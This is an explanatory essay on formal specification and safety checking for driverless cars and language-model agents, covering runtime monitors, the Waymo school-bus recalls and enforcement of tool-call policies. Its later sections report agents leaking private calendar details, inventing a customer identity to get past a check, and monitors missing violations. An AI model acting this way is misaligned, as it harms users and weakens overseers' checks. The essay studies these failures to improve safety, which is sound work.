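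GPT-4.1 scored 92% on these goals, compared with at most 75% on the traffic rules. With results this different, it is hard to quote a single accuracy figure for "translation into logic". The scoring also varies. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) counts a formula as correct if it is identical to the reference or if another language model judges it equivalent.

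An error can be as small as one symbol. *VERINA* (2025) includes a specification in which a language model wrote "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", which ruled out a valid case.

### Proof is getting cheaper

Until recently, proof was the part of verification that took the most work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that it used to require years of expert effort. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its AI, Claude, write machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

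The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned these tests into statements to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports the result that the tested programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes and on a model of a particular processor and operating system.

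This is a valuable guarantee, and the specification was easy to write because "does not crash" means much the same for every library. But a program proved not to crash can still give wrong answers, such as measuring a 20-metre gap as 35 metres.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude also wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, in 11 days. The theorem can be stated in one line, and mathematicians agree about what it means, but nobody has a similarly short and agreed definition of careful driving.

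Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that language models suit writing proofs because the proof checker rejects a faulty proof and the model tries again. No such checker exists for a faulty specification, because the intended meaning is in people's heads. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells verification, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

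A high rate of accepted proofs can be almost no evidence that programs are correct. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, recreated an existing method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On one set of simple coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs came with a proof tied to a separately defined specification, and 94.7% stated no condition that the result had to meet. The method's prompt contained no such conditions, so the fault was in using the acceptance rate to measure correctness.

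Vempaty and colleagues' system required every proof to refer to a named specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. This can happen when the specification is too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result of at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would then pass verification.

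### Testing a rule before relying on it

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can validate a formal rule by reading it, which is the obvious way to check one. The 62 participants, some of them familiar with formal methods, read rules in signal temporal logic for a team playing capture the flag on a grid, and judged whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Their average score was 45%. Half of the rules did guarantee a win, so someone who approved every rule would have scored about 50%.

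Participants tended to approve rules, including bad ones. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People with more experience of formal methods did somewhat better. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A lawyer's approval of a formula, or of its English paraphrase, may therefore be weak evidence that the formula is right.

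Reviewers can judge concrete cases instead. Engineers write down example runs, agree on which ones the rule should allow, and let a program compare those verdicts with the formula's. For the following car, a few examples could be:

| Example run | Expected verdict | Likely cause if the formula disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| The gap becomes too short, and the car brakes promptly until it is safe | Allowed | The formula leaves no time to respond |
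| The gap becomes too short, and the car touches the brakes and then speeds up | Forbidden | The formula requires braking only once |
| Another driver cuts in, and the car restores the gap within three seconds | Allowed | The formula has no exception for cutting in |
| The car stands still on an empty road for an hour | Forbidden | The specification has no requirement to make progress |

The first example would have exposed the flaw in the early STPA rule for late commands. The forbidden runs are just as important, because a formula that allows everything would pass any test with only allowed runs. Vempaty and colleagues describe the same check for software: a program runs the specification on right and wrong answers to see whether it accepts only the right ones.

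Examples cover only the situations somebody thought of, but a program can find more. If two people formalise the same sentence separately, the program can search for a run that one formula allows and the other forbids. For the two readings of "endangered", it might find the car that pulls out 100 metres ahead of faster traffic. The lawyer can then answer a specific question about that case without knowing formal logic. But if both people misunderstood the sentence in the same way, the search won't reveal the mistake.

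Some translation tools ask the user a question when a sentence is ambiguous. Dantas and colleagues find that these questions reduce errors but don't eliminate them. They also work only if the person answering knows the rule's purpose.

Simulations and recorded traffic show how a rule works in practice. Maierhofer and colleagues found that only 37% of recorded vehicles obeyed all their formal motorway rules. This could mean that many drivers were breaking the law or that the formal rules were stricter than the law. The recordings alone can't show which explanation is right, but a traffic lawyer could review a sample of the violations and say which ones a court would recognise.

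Legal experts can also check the steps of the translation. Manas and colleagues describe a method by McLachlan and colleagues that rewrites traffic law in structured English, then in simple logic, and draws the result as a "Lawmap", a diagram of how the legal requirements follow from one another. Legal experts can then check whether the rules keep the law's intent and whether they could defend any thresholds the engineers added. If a court later decides a case differently, the engineers can add the case to their examples and rerun the whole set.

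## Does a correct specification control a system that learns and misperceives?

Suppose that engineers and lawyers have agreed on a formula, and it means exactly what they intended. A car can still break the rule in three ways:

- **It doesn't perceive the condition that triggers the rule.** The following car must brake when the gap is too short, but its radar hasn't picked up the motorcycle ahead, so its belief state contains no gap at all.
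- **Its learned policy doesn't follow the rule.** A neural network that learned to drive from data may register the motorcycle correctly and still brake too late, because nobody programmed the rule into it.
- **A fix doesn't reach every case.** Engineers retrain the network until it brakes for motorcycles in daylight, but it still fails at night.

These problems need different remedies, yet to a bystander they look the same.

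### From a rule about pedestrians to a requirement on a camera

A car's decision-making component has to treat its belief state as true, because it has nothing else to check that state against. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, conclude that a correct decision rule can therefore produce unsafe behaviour. They call a belief state a "hazardous internal system state" when it differs significantly from the real world or from the car's own real condition.

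The word "significantly" is there because every belief state is slightly wrong. If the software takes a tenth of a second to process an image and the car is closing on an obstacle at 10 m/s, the measured gap is a metre too large by the time the software can use it. A slightly longer minimum gap can allow for that error, but not for a pedestrian who is missing from the belief state. Pairing true states with belief states, as Hawkins and colleagues do, shows analysts where an error is dangerous. They then have to work out how good the perception must be.

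Suppose the rule is that the car must stop for any pedestrian in its path. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 22.5 metres to stop, and it covers another 7.5 metres during a response time of half a second. If the camera takes ten images a second and the software needs five in a row before it classifies something as a pedestrian, the car travels a further 7.5 metres. The camera and its software must therefore detect a pedestrian at least 37.5 metres away. On a wet road, where the car might brake at only 3 m/s², that distance rises to 52.5 metres.

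The requirement also needs a limit on missed pedestrians. Suppose the software misses a pedestrian in 10% of images. If the misses were independent, it would miss the same person five times in a row only once in 100,000 cases. But a person in dark clothes under a broken street lamp is about as hard to see in the next image as in this one, so the real rate could be far higher. A test that counts errors per image can make the software look much safer than it is.

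False alarms need a limit too. Molloy and McDermid give the example of an emergency brake that acts when there is no obstacle, which leads to a limit on how often the perception software may report an object that isn't there. At ten images a second, one false pedestrian in every 10,000 images would mean three or four an hour. Waiting until a pedestrian appears in several images in a row filters out most of these, but leaves less distance to stop.

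### Why the network has no specification of its own

Engineers can keep dividing a requirement for brakes into smaller ones, such as a pressure for the pump and a level of friction for the pads. They can't do this with a neural network. For example, they train a network to recognise pedestrians because they can't define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Molloy and McDermid note that developers don't explicitly specify or write what a learned function does, which is a problem for the older methods of safety engineering.

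In practice, the training images largely serve as the specification. The network learns to classify as a pedestrian whatever resembles the examples that people labelled as pedestrians. If the images include no wheelchair users, there is no written statement in which a reviewer could find and correct the omission. Engineers can write requirements for the images, covering clothing, posture, lighting and weather, but these requirements do not determine what the network learns from the images.

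Molloy and McDermid list three sources of uncertainty in a learned model. For pedestrian detection, they could look like this:

| Source | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Model fit | The network misses some pedestrians even in clear daylight | More training, or a better network |
| Data quality | Rain on the lens blurs the image | A cleaner lens, or a second type of sensor |
| Scope compliance | Engineers trained the network in a dry city and the car is now driving in snow | A narrower operating domain |

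A network often gives a confidence figure, such as 93% for "pedestrian". Molloy and McDermid warn that such figures are usually not statistically robust, and that learned models are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in training. An engineer therefore can't assume that 93 of every 100 such detections are correct. The figure is likely to be least reliable in the unusual situations where its accuracy matters most.

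### STPA for a policy that nobody wrote

Some systems learn how to make decisions as well as how to perceive. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward based on the results. It gradually adjusts its policy, the mapping from observations to actions, to increase the reward.

A reward is a weak way to express a rule. Like a planner that adds up weighted violations, a drone's learned policy may take it too close to a tree if the shorter route adds more reward than the penalty subtracts. The trained network also has no separate tree-avoidance module that an analyst could examine.

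Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt STPA to such policies. Their main change is to replace much of the reasoning about the controller with experiments on it:

| Part of the analysis | STPA | RL-STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Name the losses, hazards and constraints | The same |
| Structure | Draw the controllers, their commands and the feedback | Divide the mission into phases and test the policy in each |
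| Unsafe control actions | Find contexts in which a command is dangerous | Find dangerous behaviour in each phase, including responses that are too weak or too strong |
| Loss scenarios | Work out why the controller might give the command | Disturb the sensors, the motors and the surroundings, and look for patterns in the failures |
| Requirements | Constrain the design | Limit where the policy may operate, or change its reward and training, then repeat the analysis |

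Engineers train the policy on the whole mission but test the phases separately. The disturbances include random noise, blockage of up to half the field of view, sensor delays of up to five frames, fog, and wind of up to 40 mph.

Senczyszyn and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that delivers parcels in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They trained the policy for 20 million time steps and divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Their results cover obstacle avoidance, where the drone has to get past a tree. It succeeded on every flight in still air and in a light breeze, on 95% of flights in a wind of 4.5 m/s, on 55% at 9 m/s and on 40% at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded on 90%. In most failures, the drone manoeuvred to avoid the tree but steered too weakly or, in wind, sometimes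 too strongly.

They conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, including wind of up to 4.5 m/s. This overstates what their results show. Even in still air, the drone sometimes came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which broke their own constraint but didn't lead to a loss. The still-air result also comes from only 20 flights without a failure, which by the rule of thumb for track tests rules out only failure rates above about 15%. If the result at 4.5 m/s also comes from 20 flights, the one failure is compatible with a true rate of around 20%.

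The experiments were still useful because they showed that a policy with a perfect record in calm air fails almost half the time in a moderately strong wind. An analyst with a table of unsafe control actions might have listed wind as a possible cause, but couldn't have said at what wind speed the policy starts to fail.

Senczyszyn and colleagues then added training at each level of wind and a penalty for flying too close. They leave the results to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the new training corrected the behaviour. They also acknowledge that they can find correlations between conditions and failures but have a limited understanding of the causes, which makes a fix hard to trust. For example, more training in steady wind may or may not prepare the drone for gusts, so engineers have to test it in gusts to find out.

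### Blocking an unsafe action from outside

If engineers can't show that a learned policy follows a rule, they can add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks each proposed action against the rules and blocks or replaces any action that breaks them. They can write and verify the monitor in the ordinary way, without knowing why the policy proposed an action. A monitor works best for safety properties, because blocking actions can't make the car reach its destination.

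Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, built a monitor for a car whose decisions come from a language model. It works as follows:

1. A program describes the scene in words, including the road, the car's speed and the vehicles nearby.
2. The language model ranks a few pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane".
3. The program translates each pair into temporal logic. For example, "accelerate" means that the acceleration always stays above 0.2 m/s². It can add formal traffic rules to the formula.
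4. Starting with the highest-ranked pair, it computes the reachable set, meaning every state that the car could reach while it obeys the formula and avoids the space that other vehicles may occupy. If the set becomes empty at any moment within the planning period, the car can't carry out the pair safely, and the program moves on to the next one.
5. If no pair passes, the car follows a fail-safe plan, for example by braking to a standstill.

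Lin and colleagues describe a car that approaches a German junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane, but the reachable set was empty after 2.4 seconds because the vehicle ahead would block the car. The second choice, to change lane at a steady speed, also failed. The third, to slow down and stay in lane, passed the collision check but failed when the researchers added rules on safe distance, abrupt braking and speed limits. The car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. The fail-safe plan then stopped the car.

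They compared versions of their system with DiLu, an earlier driving program based on a language model, in a motorway simulator. Each version drove 90 runs of six seconds in three kinds of traffic:

| Version | Runs without a collision | Average steps, out of 30, with no collision and every rule obeyed | Steps under the fail-safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 67 | 10 | None available |
| Monitor that predicts the most likely movement of other vehicles | 72 | 12 | 7% |
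| The same, with traffic rules | 89 | 20 | 25% |
| Monitor that allows for every movement it considers possible | 90 | 15 | 6% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 90 | 21 | 26% |

The monitor clearly helped, but its performance depended on how it predicted other traffic. When it used only the most likely movements and no traffic rules, it had 25 collision-free runs out of 30 in the lightest traffic, slightly fewer than DiLu's 28. In dense traffic, another driver's unexpected move could leave the car with no safe action, and the fail-safe plan then came too late.

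The 90 perfect runs add up to only nine minutes of driving, so they provide little evidence about rare events. The better evidence is the mathematical argument that a safe plan is always available if the other vehicles behave within the assumed limits.

With the traffic rules enforced, the car spent about a quarter of its time under the fail-safe plan, and in the lightest traffic it travelled 86 metres per run instead of 114. Lin and colleagues explain that most runs began with the car too close to the one ahead, so it had to brake hard at the start. Even so, a car that often brakes hard in real traffic could cause hazard H-2, in which it slows sharply without need, so engineers have to include the monitor in the hazard analysis as well.

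Lin and colleagues also added the traffic rules to the language model's instructions, but this made its first choice only slightly more likely to be safe, so they left the rules out of the standard instructions and relied on the check. The check took 0.03 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to answer, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel 111 metres. A small model running on the researchers' own computer took 0.7 seconds. Newer models may be faster, but the car doesn't skip the check even when the model is slow, because a late answer triggers the fail-safe plan.

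### A monitor with the wrong picture

Lin and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes the program receives the predicted positions of all obstacles, and that the strength of the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those predictions. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the program treats the space she occupies as free. The reachable set is then too large, and the monitor approves a plan that runs her over. The Cruise car's software in San Francisco did not register that anyone was underneath the car, so a monitor using the same information would probably have allowed it to pull over.

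The tests used simulated and recorded traffic, so they show how well the monitor controls the language model but do not test the camera. Engineers can reduce the monitor's dependence on the camera by giving it its own sensor. A simple radar can't distinguish a pedestrian from a post, but it may register that something is there, which is enough for a rule against driving into things. Rules that depend on what the object is require more, since a monitor that keeps the car stopped for a school bus has to recognise the bus and its signals.

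A monitor also enforces only the rules it was given. Senczyszyn and colleagues object that such safety wrappers work for known hazards but struggle with behaviour that nobody anticipated.

### Waymo and the school buses

The rule about school buses is unusually clear. Under Texas law, a driver who approaches a school bus that is displaying its stop signals must stop and stay stopped. For the second half of the rule, with X for "at the next step", engineers could write

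□((stopped ∧ signals on) → X(signals on → stopped))

If the car is standing still and the bus signals are on, the car must not move at the next step unless the signals have turned off.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly broke the rule. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October after one of the cars passed a bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered earlier incidents of this kind highly likely.

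Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software included a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this method, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way.

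In those incidents the car had begun to obey the rule, so it can't have missed the bus completely. Instead, one sensible requirement overrode another. The feature had caused no such trouble before the new predictions, so analysing it alone could easily have missed the problem. A monitor that enforced the formula would have kept the car where it was, provided the monitor recognised the signals.

Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The new software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped, and includes other improvements around school buses. The company filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fixes sufficient and declined a request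 from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

The incidents continued, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for a bus on the other side of the road and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

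On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said its software fix was complete, and that NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". The total number of incidents is confidential.

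The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the query opened almost a year later. If 20 incidents had happened in those nine weeks and 30 in the following 35 weeks of school, the rate would have fallen from more than two a week to less than one.

The figures from Austin suggest some improvement. The school district had counted 19 incidents when it asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports an average of 1.5 a week, with five incidents after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, since the rollout lasted until 17 November. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*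 reports a total of 24 by mid-January, which is a slower pace, though the schools had also been closed for Christmas.

Waymo's reply is encouraging if the record is complete, but a car is cited only if somebody catches it and issues a ticket. Incidents without a citation also matter. The first known case of the original fault led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

### What each cause would imply

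NHTSA has not yet established why the later incidents happened. The main possibilities would lead engineers to change different things:

| Possible cause | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| The car doesn't recognise the bus or its signals | The rule is sound, but the detection requirement is too weak or the tests omit some views of a bus. The car also needs a rule for doubtful cases, such as staying stopped |
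| A remote assistant gives a wrong answer | The control structure must include the assistant, and the analysts must treat a mistaken "no" as an unsafe control action |
| Another feature still overrides the rule | Removing one conflict was not enough. Engineers need a clear ranking of the rules, or a monitor that blocks movement whatever the reason for it |
| A later update brought the behaviour back | Engineers must repeat the school-bus tests before every release |
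| The rule in the software omits a type of road or signal | The specification itself is wrong, and engineers have to validate it again against state law |

More than one could be true. In the January incident, a person gave the wrong answer, but the car asked only because its software had not determined whether the signals were active. Better detection might have made the question unnecessary. The analysts could also require that a car stopped for a possible school bus not move on a single "no" from the remote assistant while its cameras still show flashing lights. A standard STPA would produce that requirement, as long as its diagram included the remote assistant.

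If most of the incidents turn out to be failures of perception, neither a better formula nor a monitor that shares the car's cameras will help much. If they come from competing features, the specification needs to change, and the incidents would support the engineers who want every rule and its priority written down.

These causes can be hard to separate, as a similar recall shows. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars entered motorway construction zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. On 18 May 2026, seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo improved how its cars recognise construction zones and how they prioritise hazards, and made them slow down when they detect a possible zone. It had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

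CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California banned the cars from its motorways, and Waymo withdrew them from motorways across the country. For now, the remedy is a narrower operating domain, which works regardless of what caused the incidents.

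## Does the method work for software agents built on language models?

When Waymo withdrew its cars from motorways, it could state exactly where they would no longer drive. Such limits are harder to set for a software agent built on a language model, because its user can ask for almost anything. The model reads the request, then repeatedly calls a tool, such as a calendar or a payment system, reads the result and chooses the next step.

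The concepts of hazard analysis carry over fairly well:

| | Following car | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control action | "Brake" | A tool call, such as "send email" |
| Surroundings | The road and other vehicles | Data, and other people's accounts and inboxes |
| Feedback | The gap and the speeds | Whatever text the tools return |
| Task | Reach the destination | Whatever the user asks for |
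| Harm | A crash | A leaked secret, a lost record or a wrong payment |

The biggest difference between a language-model agent and a system that relies on radar is the feedback each receives. A web page or an email can contain an instruction that the model may follow, whereas a radar reading can be wrong but never contains an instruction.

### A calendar agent, step by step

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues and mentions the treatment, even though every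 tool worked and nobody attacked the system.

The analysis has four steps:

1. List the stakeholders. The user is a direct one, and the other people at the meeting are indirect ones.
2. Write down what each of them values, and invert it into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The others value timely news, so hearing late about a change is a loss.
3. Look for behaviour that could cause each loss, such as putting private information in an email.
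4. Decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements to prevent them.

Doshi and colleagues arrive at two requirements and turn each into a specification that a program could check:

| Requirement | Specification | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Notification emails contain only essential details of the event, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | Details of an event are private from anyone not attending it, and anything derived from them is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private from its recipient | Where data may flow |
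| After changing an event, the agent promptly notifies all the other attendees | Every change is directly followed by one email to each attendee | The order of calls |

The second specification can be written in ordinary temporal logic. With one other attendee, it is □(event changed → X email sent), where X means "at the next step" and replaces "promptly". The first specification needs a different technique, information-flow control, because a formula about the order of calls doesn't cover what an email contains. In this technique, software attaches a label such as "private" to each piece of data and carries the label wherever the data goes.

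On a strict reading, the two specifications conflict in the example they were written for. The agent chose three o'clock because of the clinic appointment, so the new time is derived from private information and the first specification forbids sending it to Bob. But the second specification requires an email to Bob. The user can resolve this by confirming that the time isn't private, which the first specification allows. Engineers would probably want a narrower definition of "derived", so that the user didn't have to confirm this for every meeting.

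Doshi and colleagues then sort tool calls into four levels of enforcement:

| Level | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The call never goes ahead | Emailing private data |
| Mustlist | The call has to happen | One email to each attendee after a change |
| Allowlist | The call goes ahead without a question | The first notification to each attendee |
| Confirmation | The user decides | Including private information in an email |

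The allowlist matters because people who have to approve every step get used to clicking "yes". Developers can also choose how strict to be. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that blocks all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent presumably has to list them to find a clash, so this policy would also stop it from telling anyone about a change. A less strict policy hides unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

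A program outside the agent would enforce all this, and it would depend on the labels. Doshi and colleagues want the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, to require labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and how trustworthy its output is. If a clinic appointment is wrongly labelled "public", the program will let it through, just as a runtime monitor in a car will approve a path through a pedestrian whom the camera missed.

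To test the idea, they modelled the agent's steps, tools and messages in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every possible run up to a fixed size. Without the policies, the analyser quickly found a run in which private data reached an outside email. It found no such run once the policies were added, and useful runs, such as rescheduling an event and emailing the participants, were still possible.

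This result applies to a bounded model, not a deployed system. The search would miss a leak that needs more steps than the bound allows. The Alloy model also takes the labels as given. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that intercepts real tool calls.

### What enforcement costs

Blocking a bad call can prevent harm but leave the user's task unfinished. Dantas and colleagues survey the evidence on whether agents both avoid harm and finish the task. They searched six databases in May 2026 and included 38 studies after a single reviewer screened 71 records. Three of the team repeated the search in September and found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed. They give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, so the two most striking figures are worth checking against their sources.

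*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a monitor that is meant to act before an agent breaks a rule. It cut unsafe actions by a simulated household agent by 65.37%. A rule might, for example, forbid the agent to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor describes each moment with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. From 30 recorded runs of a task, it estimates how often each combination of facts leads to each of the others. While the agent works, the monitor uses these estimates to calculate the chance that the rest of the run will stay safe. If that chance falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or prompts it to reconsider.

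| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the agent below a 50% chance of staying safe | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Prompts the agent to reconsider below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stops the agent below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The 65.37% comes from the third row. In 100 runs, that monitor prevented about 27 unsafe ones, but the agent completed about 12 fewer tasks and one run in seven was still unsafe. The strictest monitor prevented nearly all the harm but also kept the agent from completing most of its work. Prompting did better on both safety and task completion than stopping the agent at 50%, which suggests that what happens after an intervention matters as much as how early it comes. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

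Dantas and colleagues also report that blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks done both safely and correctly in most settings. This result comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. The study used two small open models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters. In some versions, the same model also acted as a verifier that could reject a proposed tool call and ask for another. After three rejections in a row, the last proposed call went ahead anyway, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the conversations with a verifier.

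Agents without a verifier completed only 0 to 2.6% of tasks safely, and agents with one completed 0 to 5.3%. Overall success hardly changed either, so the full results don't support the conclusion that blocking ruined the tasks. These models performed poorly even without a verifier, and they broke a rule in most of the tasks they completed.

The most common violation in the shop was inventing a customer's identity. When one customer hesitated to give personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with a made-up postcode, and the database accepted it. The 94% applies only to the larger model in the shop. With the stricter verifier, that model completed 21.5% of the shop's tasks, but only 0.6% without a violation. If the verifier had caught 94% of the violations that mattered, more of the completed tasks should have been free of them. It probably missed most of the invented identities, since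 Sah and colleagues note that verifiers of this kind struggle to determine where an identifier came from. They suggest a check in ordinary code that rejects any identifier the agent didn't get from an earlier step.

Checks in code do much better. The group behind the calendar study added them to three agents in a follow-up, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026). A typical check confirms that a ticket belongs to the person who wants to cancel it.

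| Agent and model | Runs with a violation, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The agents committed no violations with the checks in place, but only because the experiment counted violations of the rules that the checks enforce. The completion figures are more informative. None fell, although the two airline gains are small enough to be chance. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped the agents by explaining what was wrong and letting them try something else. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also reports that simple checks can raise task success by blocking database changes that would have made the task impossible.

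None of these checks can make an agent do something it has forgotten, such as notifying Bob. Enforcing the mustlist requires a plan. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system in which the model first writes its plan as a state machine with tool calls on the transitions. A verifier then checks that every call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it obeys the policy, including any required follow-up. Suppose an airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only if the passenger hasn't flown yet. A plan that checks the booking time and then cancels would fail verification, because it never checks whether the passenger has flown. A monitor also checks each call as it happens, and if it blocks one, the agent can see from the plan what else it could do.

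On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria had no violations. It raised the share of tasks completed without a violation by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative. The largest gain was in the shop with Claude Opus 4.6, where the share rose from 46.5% to 90.4%.

With no safeguards, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of a set of long computer tasks, but only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%. Soteria also raised its average cost per airline task from about $0.32 to $0.80. As before, "no violations" means only that the agent didn't violate the formulas. The researchers needed a few hours per set of tasks to formalise the policies, with help from a language model. While auditing the results, they found and corrected formulas that didn't match the policy and added others that were missing. A company using such a system would need to find these errors before they affected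 its customers.

The studies suggest that enforcement has large drawbacks when a weak model checks its own actions, but that its benefits can offset them when code does the checking and a capable model is given a useful reason for each refusal.

### Narrow agents and general ones

Each of these agents does one kind of job. Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent because they think a general-purpose agent's wide scope makes precise safety requirements hard to state. An airline agent can cancel, refund and rebook, and a person can go through those actions one by one, which isn't possible for an assistant that controls a whole computer.

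Hong and colleagues examined 80 published tests of agent safety. None of the 55 tests for general-purpose agents stated checkable rules for the agent as a whole, while five of the 25 tests for narrow agents did. This fits the claim but doesn't prove it, because designers may have left out rules they could have written, and most of the narrow tests lacked such rules too. Overall, 61% of the tests gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only goals such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

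STPA's long lists are a problem even for a narrow agent. Hong and colleagues ran an automated STPA on the medical records assistant and got 5,138 candidate requirements. They took a random 4%, merged those and sampled again, leaving 38 to study. Random sampling was reasonable for an experiment, but a hospital couldn't choose its safety requirements that way.

Code could enforce 74% of the requirements they did study across the three agents, nearly always with a simple check. The rest included rules about tone, common sense and not making things up. One airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a program could block compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". This is easy to enforce, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get nothing, which is the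 same problem as concretising "endangered", though with less at stake.

*ARGOS* (2026) argues that hazard analysis normally begins with a fixed list of functions, which a robot that takes open-ended instructions doesn't have. One response is to analyse each request as it arrives. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a language model checks every command for four kinds of hazard, looking in turn at the task, the surroundings and the user. The model must flag anything it doesn't know about the user rather than assume there is no risk. This extends the analysis to tasks that engineers didn't foresee, but its quality is limited by the model, and no engineer reviews it before the robot acts.

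Another option is to attach rules to tools, such as "never delete a file without a backup", that apply whatever the user is trying to do. A general agent could have a few dozen of these rules, and they would prevent some of the worst accidents. But the agent couldn't use them to work out which of two permitted actions the user would want.

### Written principles and trained judgement

OpenAI relies on a different kind of specification, the Model Spec, which is a public document in ordinary English about how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework", but it is not formal in the logician's sense, and no program can check a run against it. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty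 and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's reasoning is that more capable models will increasingly meet situations "their instructions don't explicitly address" and will need good judgement there.

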